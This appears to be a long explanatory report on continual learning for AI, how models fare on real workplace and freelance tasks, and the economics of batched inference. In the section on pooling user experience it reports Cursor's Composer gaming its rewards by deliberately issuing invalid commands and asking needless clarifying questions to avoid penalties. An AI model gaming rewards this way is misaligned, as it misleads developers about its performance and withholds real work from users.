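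Written comments contain much more information than a pass-or-fail result, but they are few and often concern one narrow point. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, give the example of learning a user's preference from a single message. Repeated training on so little material makes a model more likely to lose general abilities. In their experiments, they had to fill each batch of training data with paraphrases to teach the model single facts.

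Self-distillation is meant to get more training signal from a correction or a good example. One copy of the model, the teacher, has the correction or example in its context window. Another copy, the student, attempts the task without it, and training moves the student's prediction for each token towards the teacher's. The model gets feedback on every token instead of one score at the end, but the method works only if the model can already learn the lesson from context.

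### Context and adapters on the same tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches directly. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 109 tasks in four environments: a Python code library, a set of simulated apps, a simulated science laboratory and a financial database. The model worked through the tasks in each environment one after another, in five random orders. It made attempts in batches of 16, and its score counted only the first batch at each task, made before it had learned anything from that task.

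In the context condition, the model's context included transcripts of its earlier successes, up to the allotted space. In the weights condition, GRPO trained a rank-32 adapter that carried over from task to task. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Environment | No learning | Weights | Context | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 13.4 | 21.8 | 33.4 | 37.6 |
| Simulated apps | 57.7 | 61.3 | 78.2 | 74.5 |
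| Science laboratory | 15.6 | 31.8 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Financial database | 28.5 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 37.0 | 49.4 | 51.6 |

Rereading transcripts helped far more than training, and adding training to rereading helped only a little more on average. Self-distillation alone scored 27.1%, slightly worse than no learning. Training did as well as rereading only in the database environment. That environment also had about twice as many tasks as the others, so training might catch up over longer periods, but the difference is too small to support that conclusion.

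The transcripts also made the model more likely, once it knew the database, to submit a repair without running a single query to check the data. Adding GRPO restored the checks, and the model still spent less effort rediscovering how the other environments worked. The model seems to have learned about its surroundings from context, while training improved how it used that knowledge. If this holds for office work, Lambert and Patel could each be right about part of the job.

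A few dozen tasks can't show whether a system would keep improving for six months. The experiment also favored the weights condition, since few workplaces offer 16 attempts and an automatic grader. A company could give its AI the transcripts without having either.

### Changing selected weights or learning while reading

Another way to reduce forgetting is to choose carefully which weights to change. Lin and colleagues used a model with a memory layer, a table of a million slots from which the model reads only a few for each token. For each new lesson, they updated only the slots that the model used heavily for that lesson but rarely for ordinary text. In the invoice example, this would be like finding a weight that affects only long-standing overseas customers.

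In one experiment, a 1.3-billion-parameter model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and then took a separate test of general questions. Its test score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights and by 71% with LoRA. With sparse updates, the model learned as many new facts and its score fell by 11%. This method requires a memory layer, which most models don't have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports adding such layers to an existing pretrained model, again with little forgetting. Both experiments mainly tested facts, so they provide less evidence about practised skills.

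Test-time training goes further and changes the model's weights while it reads. The model predicts each token of the document and adjusts some of its weights to reduce the errors. Tandon and colleagues trained a model beforehand to benefit from these updates. Their model has direct access to only the most recent 8,000 tokens. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates part of each layer in its final quarter, while the rest of each layer stays fixed to protect older knowledge.

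Tandon and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model predicted the text of books as well as a standard model that could look back at the entire context, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. But it found a pass key hidden in the text only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model. Tandon and colleagues compare this to a person who remembers the intuition from a first lecture but not the lecturer's exact words. Many jobs require both intuition and exact recall, so a system that learned this way would still need files for details such as account numbers and contract terms.

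The new weights are normally used for a single document or session. To keep them longer, a provider would have to store a different set for every user. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) uses a smaller version of the idea. An agent writes summaries or question-and-answer pairs during a task and stores what it learns in a low-rank adapter, while the base weights stay fixed.

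Google researchers have proposed new model designs for the same purpose. Titans has a small memory module that updates itself when the input is surprising. Nested Learning divides more of the model into blocks that update at different speeds, so that fast blocks can learn new information while slow ones retain older knowledge. In one test, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Models using ordinary learning from context lost the first language when they learned the second, but a version with blocks updating at three speeds retained nearly all of it.

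The largest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million parameters. Nested Learning trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model from scratch and adapted an existing one with 8 billion. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was "not a breakthrough" and probably just made the model forget a little less. He added that people still have to supply it with neatly packaged data. Ali Behrouz, the lead author, also doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

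### Retraining one customer's copy

A firm that needs larger changes can take a full copy of a model and train all of its weights. Thomson Reuters switched to this approach after using LoRA. According to Lorica, the company starts with a strong open-weight model, continues pretraining it on its own data, and then adds several rounds of training for particular tasks. The firm must repeat this work whenever it wants a better base model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) says there is no reliable way to roll back an error once training has spread it through the weights.

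Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested how well training can add new knowledge to a model in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They collected Wikipedia articles, about 200,000 tokens in total, on natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. Direct questions were about facts in an article. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depended on those facts without mentioning them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with strict marking for the direct questions.

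| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

Self-distillation nearly matched a search engine that always returns the right article, which a real one would sometimes fail to do. It also let one model learn three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones, while ordinary training on examples made each skill decline as soon as training on the next began. Self-distillation needed about 2.5 times as much computing as ordinary training. Its advantage grew from four percentage points at 7 billion parameters to seven at 14 billion, so results from small models may understate what the method could do in frontier models.

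Other experiments are less encouraging. When O'Neill and colleagues taught facts one at a time, their best form of self-distillation retained 31%, compared with 46% for ordinary training on varied examples. Mirtaheri and colleagues got a poor result when a model learned from its own attempts, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues supplied expert demonstrations. Self-distillation probably depends on good teaching material, which is scarce in many jobs.

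A system can also hold on to old knowledge too firmly, which *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* calls "catastrophic memorizing". If a company changes its approval procedure, for example, its AI needs to forget the old one. Of the eight methods the paper compares, only self-distillation finished the three unrelated subjects with every score at or above its starting level, but it struggled to replace outdated facts. GRPO was better at that, though noisy rewards easily disrupted it.

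### Pooling the experience of many users

A provider can collect enough training data by combining its customers' experience. Javed counts Cursor's autocomplete model as a continual learner, and Cursor extended the approach to Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people using the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if performance hasn't dropped significantly.

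In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, code edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's project, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but a company that can release several versions a day has many chances to add to them.

Even with this much data, Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and needs large batches. Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail. It also began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the rewards.

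Pooling works well for lessons that apply to many users, but not for one firm's preferences or confidential work. Pooled lessons last because they become part of the model everyone uses.

### What is in commercial use

Notes and retrieval are already standard in products such as Claude and ChatGPT. Google's Vertex AI platform lets customers train low-rank adapters for its Gemini models, as Transformer reported in early 2026. In October 2026, Lorica listed Thomson Reuters, Cursor, C3 AI, ByteDance, Cisco and Reddit as companies exploring deeper customisation. Companies can start from an existing model, as Cursor did when it built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot.

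Composer is the clearest example of a product whose maker retrains it on live usage, and it learns from all its users together. Methods that change weights during inference are at an earlier stage. Jeff Dean of Google has mentioned that the company could include Titans, one such method, in a future Gemini model.

Cursor's team also said it was exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Such a version could combine frequent updates with one employer's data, which is much closer to what Patel wants from a video editor. But it would have far less data to learn from than the shared model, and each organisation would need its own adapter or copy of the weights.

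## What tests on real work show about missing experience

An AI may fail at a job because it lacks the skill or because it lacks what a person learns in the first months of working there. Forecasters need to know which, because the next model may fix a lack of skill for every employer at once, while even a much better model may still start each task without experience of the workplace. Few tests separate the two causes, and the most direct measurement of what experience is worth comes from people rather than AI systems.

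### The cost of being new to a project

METR ran a small experiment on this alongside its 2025 study of time horizons. It timed two groups of programmers on five recent issues (bugs to fix or features to add) from one of its own software projects. Outside contractors who could program but didn't know the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers, the programmers who look after the code.

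METR also gave the issues to agents running on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The agents performed like outsiders, in that they did about as well as the contractors' times would predict and worse than the maintainers' times would.

Five issues from one project are a very small sample. The contractors may also have been weaker programmers than the maintainers, in which case the ratio overstates the value of knowing the code. METR timed the contractors on their first encounter with the code, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly they would catch up.

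The ratio matters for time horizons because METR's human times usually come from people who are new to the task. Joel Becker of METR warned in a 2025 talk for AI Engineer that an expert seeing a task for the first time is a different baseline from someone who knows the work well. By November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment and colleagues. If those are a newcomer's hours and the ratio holds, someone who knows the work would need 1.5 to 5.4 hours for the same task. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, models would take another 8 to 15 months to reach tasks that take that person 27 hours. This estimate assumes that the trend carries over to work that depends on local knowledge, which Patel would dispute.

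People who know a project may also reject an outsider's work. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, counts an issue as solved if the new code passes automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares those scores with maintainers' decisions to accept or reject the code. The maintainers approved only 68% of the reference solutions, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the SWE-bench score. That gap probably includes both code that broke conventions a regular contributor would know and code that was just poor.

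Some of the missing knowledge may not be written down. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave agents real issues to solve and set up all the software they needed beforehand. The researchers still worried that the issues might not contain enough context for anyone to solve them without help.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

Epoch AI, the research group that published *GATE*, tests models on the work its own staff do. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October 2026 round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

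The November round added newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six she tested met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on a hand-graded list of requirements and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on the task of analysing a data centre.

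Epoch could not hand over 82% of its work based on such a score. The best models in October scored 65%, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) tested models in 50 simulated workplace scenarios and found a similar gap between partial and complete success. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a checkpoint score of 63% but a success rate of 35%.

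The Epoch results also leave out some of what AI can already do. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, models will always look bad on the rest.

The table sorts the failures from both rounds by whether a few months at Epoch would probably help the model. The sorting is a judgement, because a test with one attempt per task can't show what a model would have learned from feedback.

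| Failure | Would experience at Epoch help? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 crammed too much into a graphic, despite many examples of Epoch's style | Perhaps, if a designer's corrections taught it what the examples had not |
| GPT-6 Astra set too low a token limit in a pilot experiment, so 22% of runs gave no answer | Yes, a researcher would probably make this mistake only once |
| It then treated the missing answers as a key finding about the models | Not much, because any trained researcher should check for this |
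| Models struggled to pick out the key findings | Partly, since they could learn what Epoch's readers care about |
| Models reused existing ideas in research tasks | Not much |
| Models relied on their first attempts | Not much, because checking and revising are general habits |
| Models preferred their own output to better human work | No, and they would learn less from experience because of it |

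Most of these failures look like poor general judgement. People often develop good judgement through practice, but that practice doesn't have to be at Epoch, and a developer could in principle train good judgement into a model once for all customers. The list therefore gives only limited support to Patel's premise that the missing skills are specific to one firm.

The last failure in the table is an example of the unreliable self-judgement that Greenblatt expected to slow an AI's learning on the job.

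To tell how much of the shortfall comes from missing skill and how much from missing experience, Epoch would need scores from capable people in their first week on the job, working from the same files and without help. Many of them would probably fail some tasks too. The 11 tasks are also parts of several people's jobs, and none involves, for example, remembering in March why a project went wrong in January.

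### Freelance projects

Paid freelance work comes closer to testing skill alone, because a freelancer often starts with only the client's instructions and files. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the projects came from 358 freelancers and had a combined price of $144,000.

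An agent attempts each project from start to finish, and human evaluators compare the result with the one a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached about 16%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the newer models also ran with better supporting software, so not all of the improvement came from the models themselves. Fable 5 is now two versions behind, so the current rate is probably higher.

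Not knowing the client can't explain most of the remaining failures, because the freelancers often knew little about the client either. In the benchmark's first results, 45.6% of failures involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete deliverables, which are mainly failures of skill. The sixfold rise also took only eight months, and no agent had to remember one client's project when it started the next.

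But a much higher score would not show whether AI can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and two similar benchmarks are too well defined and self-contained to test that. An agent could complete all 240 projects and still do poorly in an office where nobody writes such clear instructions.

### Getting better with practice

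None of these tests lets an AI try again and improve. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had models play *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated and fairly obscure card-based game, up to 30 times in a row. The researchers used a part of the game that takes a person two to four hours to play through. They gave the models the rulebook and a database of cards, and encouraged them to take notes. Only the final fifth of the playthroughs counted towards the goal, so the models had good reason to experiment first.

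GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, and all stayed far below an expert's 20 objectives out of 21. They repeatedly made the basic mistake of chasing objectives while ignoring threats that used up their cards. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round this way, compared with about 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. The models also tried few different decks, although the best deck may be worth twice as many points as the worst.

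The researchers then gave the models a strategy guide containing an experienced player's advice. With it, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later guide with more specific steps helped more. So the models could use at least some written lessons but were not writing equally useful ones for themselves. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write such lessons.

The expert score comes from one player's recollection. Other software around the models might have produced better results, though informal trials with Claude Code and Codex did not. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI has seen frontier models average above the median human and occasionally match top players. Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI banned in October. A high average score doesn't show that an agent learned from experience,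 because it could have spotted such a card in the database before its first game rather than discovering it through practice.

Agents seem to do better when feedback is plentiful. ByteDance researchers built 134 tasks, including scientific, programming and professional work. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours and gets detailed feedback. In July 2026 the researchers reported that agents' learning speed was roughly doubling every three months as new models came out. Office work seldom provides that much feedback in 12 hours, and an agent can improve at one task during a long run more easily than it can apply what it learned to a different one.

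*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents can use what they learn from earlier work in later work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments in the same role. Later assignments draw on findings from earlier ones. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a processor design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, gets them through a security review and writes a notice for customers. The model's weights stay fixed, but the agent can keep notes and reusable procedures within and across tasks.

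The agent has to meet every requirement of an assignment, about 27 on average, before it can start the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the assignments, and all five assignments in 23.3% of tasks. Agents got feedback after a first failure and one chance to revise. This second chance raised the score by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 combinations of model and software.

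The scoring makes the best system look weaker than it was, because one failure ends the task and all later assignments count as failed too. Suppose an agent passes 76% of the assignments it reaches. On average it will clear

0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + 0.76⁴ + 0.76⁵ ≈ 2.4 of the five,

or about 47%, and it will finish the whole task about 25% of the time. Both figures are close to the actual results, so Claude Code probably passed around three quarters of the assignments it attempted. The totals give no sign that it got better as it went along. However, the later assignments are meant to be harder, so a steady pass rate could hide some learning.

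The exam allows a cleaner comparison, because an agent can start at the fourth assignment with the earlier files supplied. If agents that completed the first three assignments did better than agents that started at the fourth, the difference would measure what experience added beyond the files. But five assignments are far fewer than a new employee would complete in six months.

### Work that AI already leads

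In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's models.

If those versions of Claude had fixed weights, as commercial models normally do, they took over a substantial share of skilled work without learning on the job in Patel's sense. Some of that work needs judgement, such as choosing the next step at a difficult point in a research session. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested this on real sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

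The 26% is still weak evidence about whole jobs. Anthropic has an interest in the result, and Hong found that models prefer their own output, which is a reason to distrust models' assessments of Claude's contribution. Claude could also lead a quarter of everyone's work without replacing anyone.

AI sped up research less than the 26% share might suggest. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Both figures can be right. Suppose the 26% had previously taken 26% of people's time, Claude now did it instantly, and people did everything else at their old pace. Research would then go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Help with the other 74% would raise that figure, and time spent supervising Claude would lower it.

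Models do much worse when they have to run a research project alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early result is based on a single target technique, and it doesn't show whether the agents lacked research skill or the experience the human researchers brought to the problem.

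The people supervising Claude at Anthropic do have that experience. They can remember which approaches failed last year and stop Claude from trying them again. Claude's share of the work could therefore rise well above 26% even if it could not do the job without them.

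## Why serving many requests together is cheap

An AI that can do a job still has to do it for less than a worker's wage, and its cost depends heavily on how many other users share its machine. Serving users one at a time can cost a thousand times as much as serving a large group together, according to Reiner Pope's lecture. The main reason is that AI chips calculate much faster than they can fetch the numbers they calculate with.

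Those numbers are mostly the model's weights, which are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside each chip. In every step, the machine moves the weights from HBM into the chips' arithmetic units and adds one token to each conversation. Each weight is used for one multiplication and one addition per conversation, so with a hundred users, moving it once serves all hundred. The number of conversations processed together in a step is called the batch size.

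### The time and cost of one step

Most large models are now sparse, meaning they use only part of their weights for each token. In most layers, a router sends the token to a few blocks of weights, called experts, and skips the rest. Different tokens go to different experts, so a batch of more than about a hundred users needs nearly all of them, and the machine has to read nearly every weight in each step.

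Pope estimates the length of a step from a few quantities:

- *B* is the batch size.
- *W* is the model's total number of weights, and *A* is the number active for one token.
- *K* is the size of one conversation's KV cache, measured as the number of weights that would fill the same space.
- *C* is the number of weights the machine can calculate with per second.
- *R* is the number of weights it can read from memory per second.

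The two times are then

compute time = *B* × *A* ÷ *C*

memory time = (*W* + *B* × *K*) ÷ *R*

Each extra user adds arithmetic and another KV cache to read, but the time spent reading the weights stays the same. The chips can calculate with one layer's weights while the next layer's weights are arriving, so the whole step takes about as long as the larger of the two times. It produces *B* tokens. Dividing by *B* gives

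machine time per token = the larger of *A* ÷ *C* and (*W* ÷ (*B* × *R*) + *K* ÷ *R*)

and multiplying this by the rent of the machine gives the cost.

On a graph of cost per token against batch size, the compute cost is a flat line. The memory cost is a curve that starts very high, falls steeply as more users share the weights, and levels off at the cost of reading one user's KV cache. The actual cost is whichever is higher. If the KV caches are small, the curve crosses the line at some batch size, and adding users beyond that point doesn't reduce the cost per token but makes everyone wait longer. If they are large, the curve stays above the line, and part of the chips' arithmetic capacity sits idle however many users there are.

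Filling a batch need not keep users waiting long. Pope compares the machine to a station where a train leaves about every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one batch waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next to start and another 20 for it to run. The interval is roughly the time the machine takes to read its entire memory once. A longer interval would not help, because the machine would only have time to read the same weights and caches again.

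### The efficient batch size

The cheapest batch is the one at which the memory curve meets the computing line. Ignoring the KV caches, this happens when *B* × *A* ÷ *C* = *W* ÷ *R*, or

*B* = (*C* ÷ *R*) × (*W* ÷ *A*)

The first bracket describes the chips. Pope puts it at about 300 and says it has stayed fairly stable across generations because arithmetic and memory have both become faster. Published specifications give similar values. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can do 720,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, enough to process 360,000 trillion weights at two operations each. It can read 576 terabytes per second from memory, or 1,152 trillion weights at half a byte each. The ratio is 312, and the same calculation for an H100 gives 303.

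The second bracket describes how sparse the model is. Pope's example is DeepSeek V3, an open Chinese model in which each token uses 8 of 256 experts, plus one shared expert that handles every token (DeepSeek 2024). In the lecture, Pope mistakenly says that the model activates 32 of the 256, which gives a ratio of 8 and an efficient batch of 2,400. The study cards that Patel published with *Reiner Pope* repeat the figure of 32. Pope probably swapped the number of active experts with the ratio, since 8 in 256 is one in 32, and he later describes a router that picks about that fraction.

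The correct ratio isn't 32 either, because many of the weights are outside the 256 experts. Zhang and Su (2025), in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models*, count the weights layer by layer. From their figures, the experts that the router chooses among hold about 654 billion weights, and each token uses one thirty-second of these, or 20 billion. The other 17 billion, which include the attention layers, the shared experts and three ordinary layers at the start, serve every token. The model therefore has 671 billion weights, with about 37 billion active, and

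*B* = 300 × (671 ÷ 37) ≈ 5,400.

A provider that stopped at 2,400 users would pay about 2.3 times the lowest possible cost per token. The correction also raises the size a provider needs to be competitive. At 64 steps per second, Pope's batch came to 128,000 tokens per second, which he estimated was a thousandth of the traffic of Google's Gemini. The corrected batch comes to about 350,000 tokens per second, nearly three times as much but still a small share of a large provider's traffic.

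Pope advises doubling or tripling the calculated batch in practice because real machines fall short of their specifications. DeepSeek reports that each expert usually handles up to 256 tokens per step while V3 is generating text, and that memory access remains the limit. Each token goes to one expert in 32, so this is consistent with a large batch, of up to about 8,200 sequences. An expert needs around 300 tokens per step before arithmetic takes longer than reading its weights, so memory access should still be the limit at 256.

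### Prefill and decode

The derivation so far covers only decode, the stage in which the model writes its output. Before that comes prefill, in which the model processes the user's input and builds the KV cache. Each token in decode depends on the one before, so a machine has to read the weights again for every token. The chips can process thousands of tokens per reading of the weights during prefill, because all the input is already available. One long document in prefill therefore keeps the arithmetic units as busy as thousands of users would in decode.

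Prices reflect this difference. Providers typically charge three to five times as much for an output token as for an input token, from which Pope infers that memory slows decode by about that factor. They charge roughly a tenth of the usual input price when they have kept the input's KV cache from an earlier request, because loading the cache takes much less work than computing it again.

A provider can run prefill and decode on separate machines, as DeepSeek does, or on the same ones. On shared machines, the chips can process new users' input with the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. This method, called chunked prefill, greatly changes the efficient batch size.

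### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with chunked prefill. Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index, runs on one rack of 72 GB200 chips. The model has a trillion weights, 32 billion of them active for each token. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB). Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000.

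To write 1,000 tokens, the machine takes 1,000 steps and reads the weights in each one:

500 GB ÷ 576,000 GB per second = 0.87 milliseconds per step, or about 868 milliseconds in all.

This time is the same for any number of users. Each user's KV cache averages about 0.28 GB, so reading it 1,000 times adds 0.5 milliseconds per user. Prefill adds about one more millisecond of reading for the whole batch. The arithmetic takes 1 millisecond per user for prefill and 0.5 for decode. For a batch of *B* users, in milliseconds,

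memory time = 869 + 0.5 × *B*

compute time = 1.5 × *B*

The two are equal when *B* is 869. Each additional user lowers the cost per token until there are about 870 users, after which the cost stays flat. Epoch AI's text also gives a lower figure of 0.3 milliseconds for the decode arithmetic, which would raise the crossover to about 1,090 users.

Pope's formula, with a ratio of about 31 for Kimi, gives a batch of more than 9,000. Using Epoch AI's specifications for the rack, the table adds the missing work one kind at a time to show where the difference comes from.

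| Work included | Computing per user | KV reads per user | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with the weights for 1,000 output tokens | 0.09 ms | none | 9,800 users |
| The same for 8,000 input tokens as well | 0.8 ms | none | 1,100 users |
| Attention arithmetic as well | 1.5 ms | none | 580 users |
| KV-cache reads as well | 1.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 870 users |

Most of the drop comes from the input. Each output token comes with eight input tokens, so each user supplies nine times as much arithmetic and the chips need about a ninth as many users to stay busy. Attention, in which a token draws on all the earlier ones, adds more arithmetic and lowers the number further. KV-cache reads raise the number of users needed, as Pope says they should, because they lengthen the memory time.

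A machine that only did decode would never reach the crossover where arithmetic takes as long as memory reads. Decode arithmetic takes at most 0.5 milliseconds per user, and reading each user's KV cache alone takes that long, so memory time would be longer at any batch size. The 870 users are enough to reach the crossover only because prefill uses the spare arithmetic capacity.

### What real machines achieve

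At the crossover, this ideal rack would write nearly 770 tokens per second for each of 870 users, many times faster than the 30 to 60 that Epoch AI saw from leading models. Real chips lose time waiting for one another and starting each calculation, and they rarely reach their advertised speeds.

To allow for this, Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The data came from InferenceX, a public benchmark of AI hardware and serving software run by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The model fit the data best with chips running at 65% of their advertised arithmetic speed and 30% of their advertised memory speed, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These changes cut the estimate for the rack from about 640,000 output tokens per second to 400,000. The lower arithmetic speed explains nearly all of the cut, since 65% of 640,000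 is 416,000.

The uncorrected estimate already included speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens and the main model checks them all in one step. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size but raises total output only 1.6 to 2 times, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

These corrections also move the crossover. With the real efficiencies in the formulas above, and leaving out the fixed delay, it rises from 870 to about 4,500 users, because more users are needed to make up for the slower memory. If speculative decoding then cuts the number of steps to a third, the crossover falls to about 550. So 870 is only a rough guide, and the throughput estimate is probably more useful for a forecast.

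Even 400,000 tokens per second may be too high. The uncorrected model overestimated output in the real runs fivefold on average, though by less in runs with higher output. The runs with the highest output also used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the figure for a rack is an extrapolation. Market prices also suggest that the figure is too high. At Pope's rough $2 per chip-hour, the rack costs $144 an hour. If it produced 400,000 output tokens per second, a million of them would cost 10 cents, including the cost of processing the eight million input tokens that go with them. Moonshot charged $4 per million for the output alone, and Epoch AI guessed that this was close to cost. If so, real serving costs are at least 40 times the theoretical figure. Doubling the rent would still leave a 20-fold gap. Idle machines, longer conversations and smaller, faster batches may explain much of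 the gap, but a forecaster who uses the theoretical cost will probably underestimate the real one.

### Why long context changes the answer

When the input grows from 8,000 tokens to 25,000, Epoch AI's crossover falls from about 870 users to 130. KV-cache reads grow in proportion to input length, so they roughly triple. Attention arithmetic during prefill rises about tenfold, because there are about three times as many tokens and each draws on about three times as many earlier ones. Since the arithmetic grows faster than the reads, far fewer users are enough to keep the chips busy.

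A low crossover makes the machine easier to fill, but each user uses much more of its capacity. Epoch AI estimates that, compared with inputs of 8,000 tokens, the same chips generate less than a third as many output tokens when inputs are 25,000 tokens long, and one fortieth as many when inputs are 128,000 tokens long.

In many other models, long context leaves the arithmetic units idle instead. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, finds that for models with conventional attention, reading the KV cache is always the bottleneck at long context, whatever the batch size. Kimi and DeepSeek V3 use latent attention, which compresses the KV cache but needs about four times as much attention arithmetic during decoding. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) finds that this brings memory reads and arithmetic much closer to balance. The smaller caches and sparse experts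 together make large batches practical, and the main obstacles become the links between chips and uneven loads across experts.

Erdil shows how much the compression saves. Mistral Large 2, which has a more conventional design, needs about 360 kilobytes of KV cache for each token of context. A 100,000-token conversation therefore has a 36 GB cache, and with more than seven users the machine spends longer reading caches than weights. On H100 chips at $2 an hour, the cache reads alone cost $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek V3's compressed cache takes about 60 kilobytes per token, so reading it costs about a sixth as much.

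These costs affect whether an AI worker can keep its experience in the context window. Patel suggested to Pope that a month of working with someone might take a context of 100 million tokens. Kimi's cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, so a context that long would fill 3.5 terabytes on a model with the same design and a long enough window. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for three such workers. Even at full memory speed, reading the cache would cost about $240 per million output tokens. With the half a million tokens of notes in *Prosaic Continual Learning*, reading the cache would cost about $1.20 per million output tokens, and the rack could hold around 700 workers. At the memory speed that Epoch AI measured, both costs would be about three times as high.

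So the choice between condensed notes and a full record changes the cost by a factor of 200. Pope doesn't see a good way around this for very long records, because HBM isn't improving quickly. Sparse attention, in which the model reads only part of the cache for each token, helps a lot, but output quality suffers if the model reads too little. He thinks typical context lengths stayed around 100,000 to 200,000 tokens for a year or two because much longer contexts would have cost too much.

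Epoch AI's figures for long input are probably too pessimistic for an agent that works through a long session. Epoch AI treats every request as new and includes the cost of processing all its input, whereas an agent usually adds a little to a conversation whose cache the provider may still have. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a newer test, AgentX, that replays the pattern of recorded programming sessions, including their pauses, parallel helpers and repeated use of the same cache. Reusing the cache removes most of the prefill work, but the chips still have to read the cache for every new token, so a very long record still adds to the cost.

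### Paying for speed

Some AI companies sell a fast mode. Patel's example costs six times as much and produces tokens 2.5 times as fast. In the simplest version of the theory, such a product should not exist, because below the efficient batch size each step takes as long as reading the weights. Serving fewer users at once would then raise the cost per token without speeding up anyone's output.

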